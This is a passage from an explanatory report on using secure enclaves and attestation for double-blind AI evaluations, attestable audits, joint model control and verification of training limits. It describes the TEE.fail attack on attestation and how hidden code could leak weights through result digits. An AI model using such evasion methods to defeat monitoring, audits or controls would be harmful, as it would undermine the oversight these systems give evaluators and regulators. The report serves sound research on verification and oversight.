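The hospital would see a genuine signature and matching hashes, so it would send its records to a machine with no protection. The attacker wouldn't need to touch the server that the hospital thought it was renting, because a key from one machine can sign an attestation for another. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

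Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this type are outside the threat model, the set of attacks the product is supposed to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no plans for a fix. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against.

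Intel's technical documentation lists only "partial" protection of confidentiality against physical attacks, and none against an attacker who restores old memory contents. If the server is in a guarded data centre, these limits matter little to customers who mainly fear hackers or an administrator working remotely, but much more to those who want to hide data from the owner of the building. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use enclaves to avoid trusting the operator.

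Intel told the researchers that it can't repair current processors with an update. Some users now check that a machine is in a known, secure data centre, or accept only particular chips. Both measures make the attack harder, but they also bring back some of the trust in the operator that enclaves were meant to remove.

In December 2025, AMD released firmware defences against a different physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considered that attack out of scope as well. According to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice*, AMD's next server processors, code-named Venice, include new mitigations for physical and side-channel attacks, with the first servers expected in the last quarter of 2026. It isn't clear whether these mitigations would stop TEE.fail.

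### Signatures and the December 2026 warning

Attestation also depends on the digital signatures on the report and on the manufacturer's certificates. Anyone who could forge these signatures could fake an attestation without physically opening a server.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and said that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards body. They didn't name the algorithms, so it is unknown whether the findings affect attestation. Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but it also declined to identify them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat,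 separate from Anthropic research*).

If the signatures used in attestation turn out to be weak, replacing them could take longer than updating a website, because the signing key comes from secrets inside the chip and some machines might need new processors. Venice adds post-quantum algorithms to its root of trust, the part of the chip that the other security checks depend on.

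## Uses in testing and governing AI

An outside test of a proprietary AI model usually requires one side to give up a secret. If the developer hands over the weights, the evaluator could copy or leak them. If the evaluator sends the test questions to the developer's servers, the developer can read and keep them.

A model that has trained on leaked test questions can score well without the ability the test was meant to measure. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a question saved in a server log may end up in the training data for the next model. *Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues, cites research by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. Contracts and promises not to log anything may prevent leaks, but the evaluator cannot check whether they have.

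Developers of the most advanced models rarely give an outside evaluator their weights so that a test can stay secret, and Trask and colleagues know of no case where this was the only reason. NIST runs a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data in an isolated environment, starting with image analysis, but a developer presumably has to trust NIST with the model.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting the privacy of both developers and evaluators, and finds that current methods protect evaluators especially poorly. This may be because developers usually set the terms of access.

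### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic tried out secure enclaves for AI evaluation in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

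The trial ran on PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for computing on data that another organisation holds. Each organisation's PySyft server held its real asset and a mock with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test using the mocks, and both organisations reviewed and approved the code. The servers then sent the real assets to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the code, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

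The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time working out what to run and approving it. The team planned to measure how long each organisation took to get internal approval for the trial, but did not report a figure.

The participants found the technical detail difficult, and some wanted something like the padlock icon that web browsers show for a secure connection. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture. That was harmless with GPT-2, but a company would probably not accept it for a commercial model.

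### The Gemini evaluation

The first test with real secrets on both sides came two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it for Google DeepMind in August. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the test. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that Google released in 2025.

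According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes AVERI as an action-oriented think tank that aims more to enable auditing of advanced AI than to do the auditing itself. AVERI used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

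Trask and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. One party rents an enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both parties check the enclave's attestation.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock model or mock test for the other to work with.
4. Each uploads its real asset and its code, with any trade secrets in the code redacted.
5. Each reviews and approves the other's code.
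6. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they agreed on.

The redactions address the previous section's problem that nobody can safely approve code they can't read. Code for running an AI model is mostly calls to open-source libraries such as PyTorch. The order of those calls may be a trade secret, but a single call that adds two lists of numbers is not. The enclave therefore checks that the redacted parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. The evaluator never learns how the model works, but knows that the hidden code can't pass the prompts to anyone outside.

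An allow-list doesn't stop hidden code from concealing data in the agreed result, for example by encoding some of the weights in the last digits of a score. In this trial the model's answers went only to the evaluators, so such a leak would have threatened Google's weights more than AVERI's prompts.

The technical report gives neither scores nor the number of prompts the evaluators used. The trial shows that the procedure can work, but adds nothing to public knowledge of how safe the model is. Half of the report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and OpenMined names Google among PySyft's early funders and supporters.

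### What AVERI had to take on trust

The report is open about three gaps in the protection:

- Google couldn't rebuild Gemini from open-source components within the project, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check all of it against an allow-list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.
- Google publishes the source code and expected hashes for the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce it and get the same hash.
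- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The first gap seems the most serious, because the allow-list was the main reason to trust hidden code. The model server did communicate through a channel meant for programs on the same machine, which is somewhat reassuring. But AVERI couldn't tell from the code alone whether there was another way out.

Google also ran the cloud, so the company that wasn't supposed to see the prompts had physical control of the machines. TEE.fail shows that Trask and colleagues were too optimistic in writing that a cloud provider couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. A cloud company that used an attack like TEE.fail to extract a chip's keys wouldn't need the chip maker's help, so it isn't enough to assume that the two won't collude.

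Google seems unlikely to attack its own servers to learn some safety prompts for a small, year-old model. An accidental leak is the more realistic danger, and the enclave probably helps a lot to prevent one. Google's ordinary logs and backups would not contain the prompts in readable form unless the uninspected code sent them out. A company would have a stronger incentive to attack if a test result could block the release of its best model.

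One remedy is to run the enclave on a third party's machines. In their report on the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues note that either party or an outside company can host the enclave, and that anyone could run the service that checks the attestation, although the parties would have to trust whoever runs it. An outside host would have physical access to both the prompts and the weights, however, so it would need to be a company that both sides trust and that has little use for either. Google, for example, might be reluctant to put Gemini on a competitor's servers.

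Tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, show how this might work. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe how the think tank ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in enclaves on a platform built by their company, Tinfoil. Besides asking the model questions, the testers recorded its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Some evaluators want this kind of access because they can miss problems if they see only a model's answers.

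Enclave protection added 33.4% to the running time with the recording tool attached, compared with 6.7% in normal use. The overhead is higher because the tool stops the processor from bundling its instructions to the GPU. Even without an enclave, the tool lengthened a task from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds in one set of runs. Adding protection raised this to 2.168 seconds, nearly five times the original.

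### Proving which model passed

The public can't tell from a double-blind test whether the model they use later is the one that passed. Bluemke and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 and proposed a trusted registry of models and audits, with cryptographic evidence that a deployed service is running a registered model. The developer of an education app, for instance, could check that the app was using a version approved for children.

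*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that researchers at the University of Cambridge have since built. The auditor agrees the test with a regulator, so the developer never has to see it. The developer then sends the encrypted model weights to an enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area where malicious code can't interfere with the rest of the system, and produces a single overall result. It then publishes an attestation that ties this result to hashes of the model and the test.

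A member of the public uses the model through a second enclave, which loads the weights only if their hash matches the published one. Each answer comes with an attestation linking the prompt and the answer to the audited model and its score. A user who gets a dangerous answer can show it and its attestation to the regulator as proof that the audit missed something.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the audit on Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which in their setup ran only on CPUs. They had to compress the model to fit, so the comparison with a GPU also involves a difference in numerical precision.

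| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and just over 8 minutes on the GPU. Very little of the difference comes from the protection itself, since the enclave was only 10% slower than the same number of cores without one. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected GPUs to have an overhead as low as fivefold. That looks pessimistic, given that the H100 and B200 measurements in the previous section found losses of well under half.

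The compression is a more lasting concern. The design lets a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. The two may still behave differently. In the test, their rates of toxic output were similar, at 2.4% and 2.6%, but their MMLU scores were 7.5 points apart. A regulator would probably want the full model tested before relying on the result.

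The prototype also has the same weakness as the Gemini trial, because Amazon both makes the enclave hardware and runs the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several makers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but a single broken enclave is then enough to leak the weights or the test.

### Private conversations and joint control

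Two other proposals by Bluemke and colleagues are less developed. The first concerns apps that handle intimate information, such as a therapy chatbot. The company needs to know whether its model is breaking safety guidelines, but its staff shouldn't be able to read what users tell the chatbot. Bluemke and colleagues suggest that privacy-enhancing technologies could let the company check the model's output without learning anything about a particular user. They describe the goal but don't present a working system.

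An enclave could do the basic job by running a second model that reads each conversation and reports only weekly totals. The hard part is deciding when to reveal more. If the total showed 12 bad answers in 10,000 conversations, the company would know it had a problem but not what had gone wrong, and somebody would probably need to see examples to fix it. If a user seemed to be in danger, the system would need a rule about whom to alert.

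The second proposal is for several parties to govern a model jointly. Companies that pool data or computing power to build a model might want to guarantee that they all share the profits. An AI company might also share control with an outside body to prove that it is obeying a law, because that body would then know how and when anyone used the model.

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) could enforce joint control of an AI model. If a company and a regulator each held one share of every weight, neither could run the model alone, and either could stop it by refusing to take part. But this works only if nobody has kept a complete copy. The company that trained the model would have had one, and it's very difficult to prove that a file no longer exists. The two might therefore have to train the model jointly under MPC, which would take far more computation than answering prompts. Even answering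 prompts under MPC is already slow for a model with 8 billion weights.

Joint governance of a whole model in this way remains a proposal. The Gemini trial included a temporary version that used an enclave instead of MPC and would run code only after both sides approved.

Bluemke and colleagues also suggest that companies could pool reports of AI accidents while keeping the sources anonymous. The system would still verify that each report came from, for example, an employee of a particular institution. They give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose odd behaviour led people to post many screenshots on Twitter, some faked. The proposal needs input verification as much as input privacy.

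### Verifying limits on training

Countries or companies that agreed to limit AI training would want proof that the others were complying, but wouldn't want to open their own data centres to rivals. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly said that slowing AI development collectively would be preferable. Competitive pressure makes slowing down alone unattractive for any of them.

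Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep records of each training run detailed enough to prove how it had produced those snapshots. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the records. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

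Checking a training record means repeating part of the training, which would normally reveal the data and methods. Hardware that both sides trust could keep these inputs private by repeating the calculation and reporting only whether the results match. Finding such hardware would be hard for rival governments when one of them physically controls the machines.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a later proposal by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification, to avoid relying on any single device. The layers include security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If a government broke the security of its own chips, an attached monitor or an employee might still expose it. Much of the technology in both schemes has yet to be built or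 properly tested.

### Adoption by institutions

Governments have started to fund or join work on double-blind testing, though none of the efforts described here requires it. In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to use PySyft for evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. The results will inform voluntary standards and best practices.

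Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) observe that developers restrict access because they worry about security, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts.

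Their report identifies seven kinds of risk, including model theft, accidental exposure and evaluators keeping access longer than they should. It rates the severity of each risk for six types of access, from sending a model questions to inspecting its internals. It also proposes technical, procedural and contractual safeguards and assigns them to developers, evaluators or both. This could help a developer decide which tests need stronger protection than ordinary access provides.

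Google supported the RUSI project, and most of the seven risks concern damage to the developer's model or its safeguards. The list is less useful to an evaluator worried about leaked questions, although it does cover access to evaluation data. The report covers only private companies and independent researchers, so it does not address how much access a government regulator should have.
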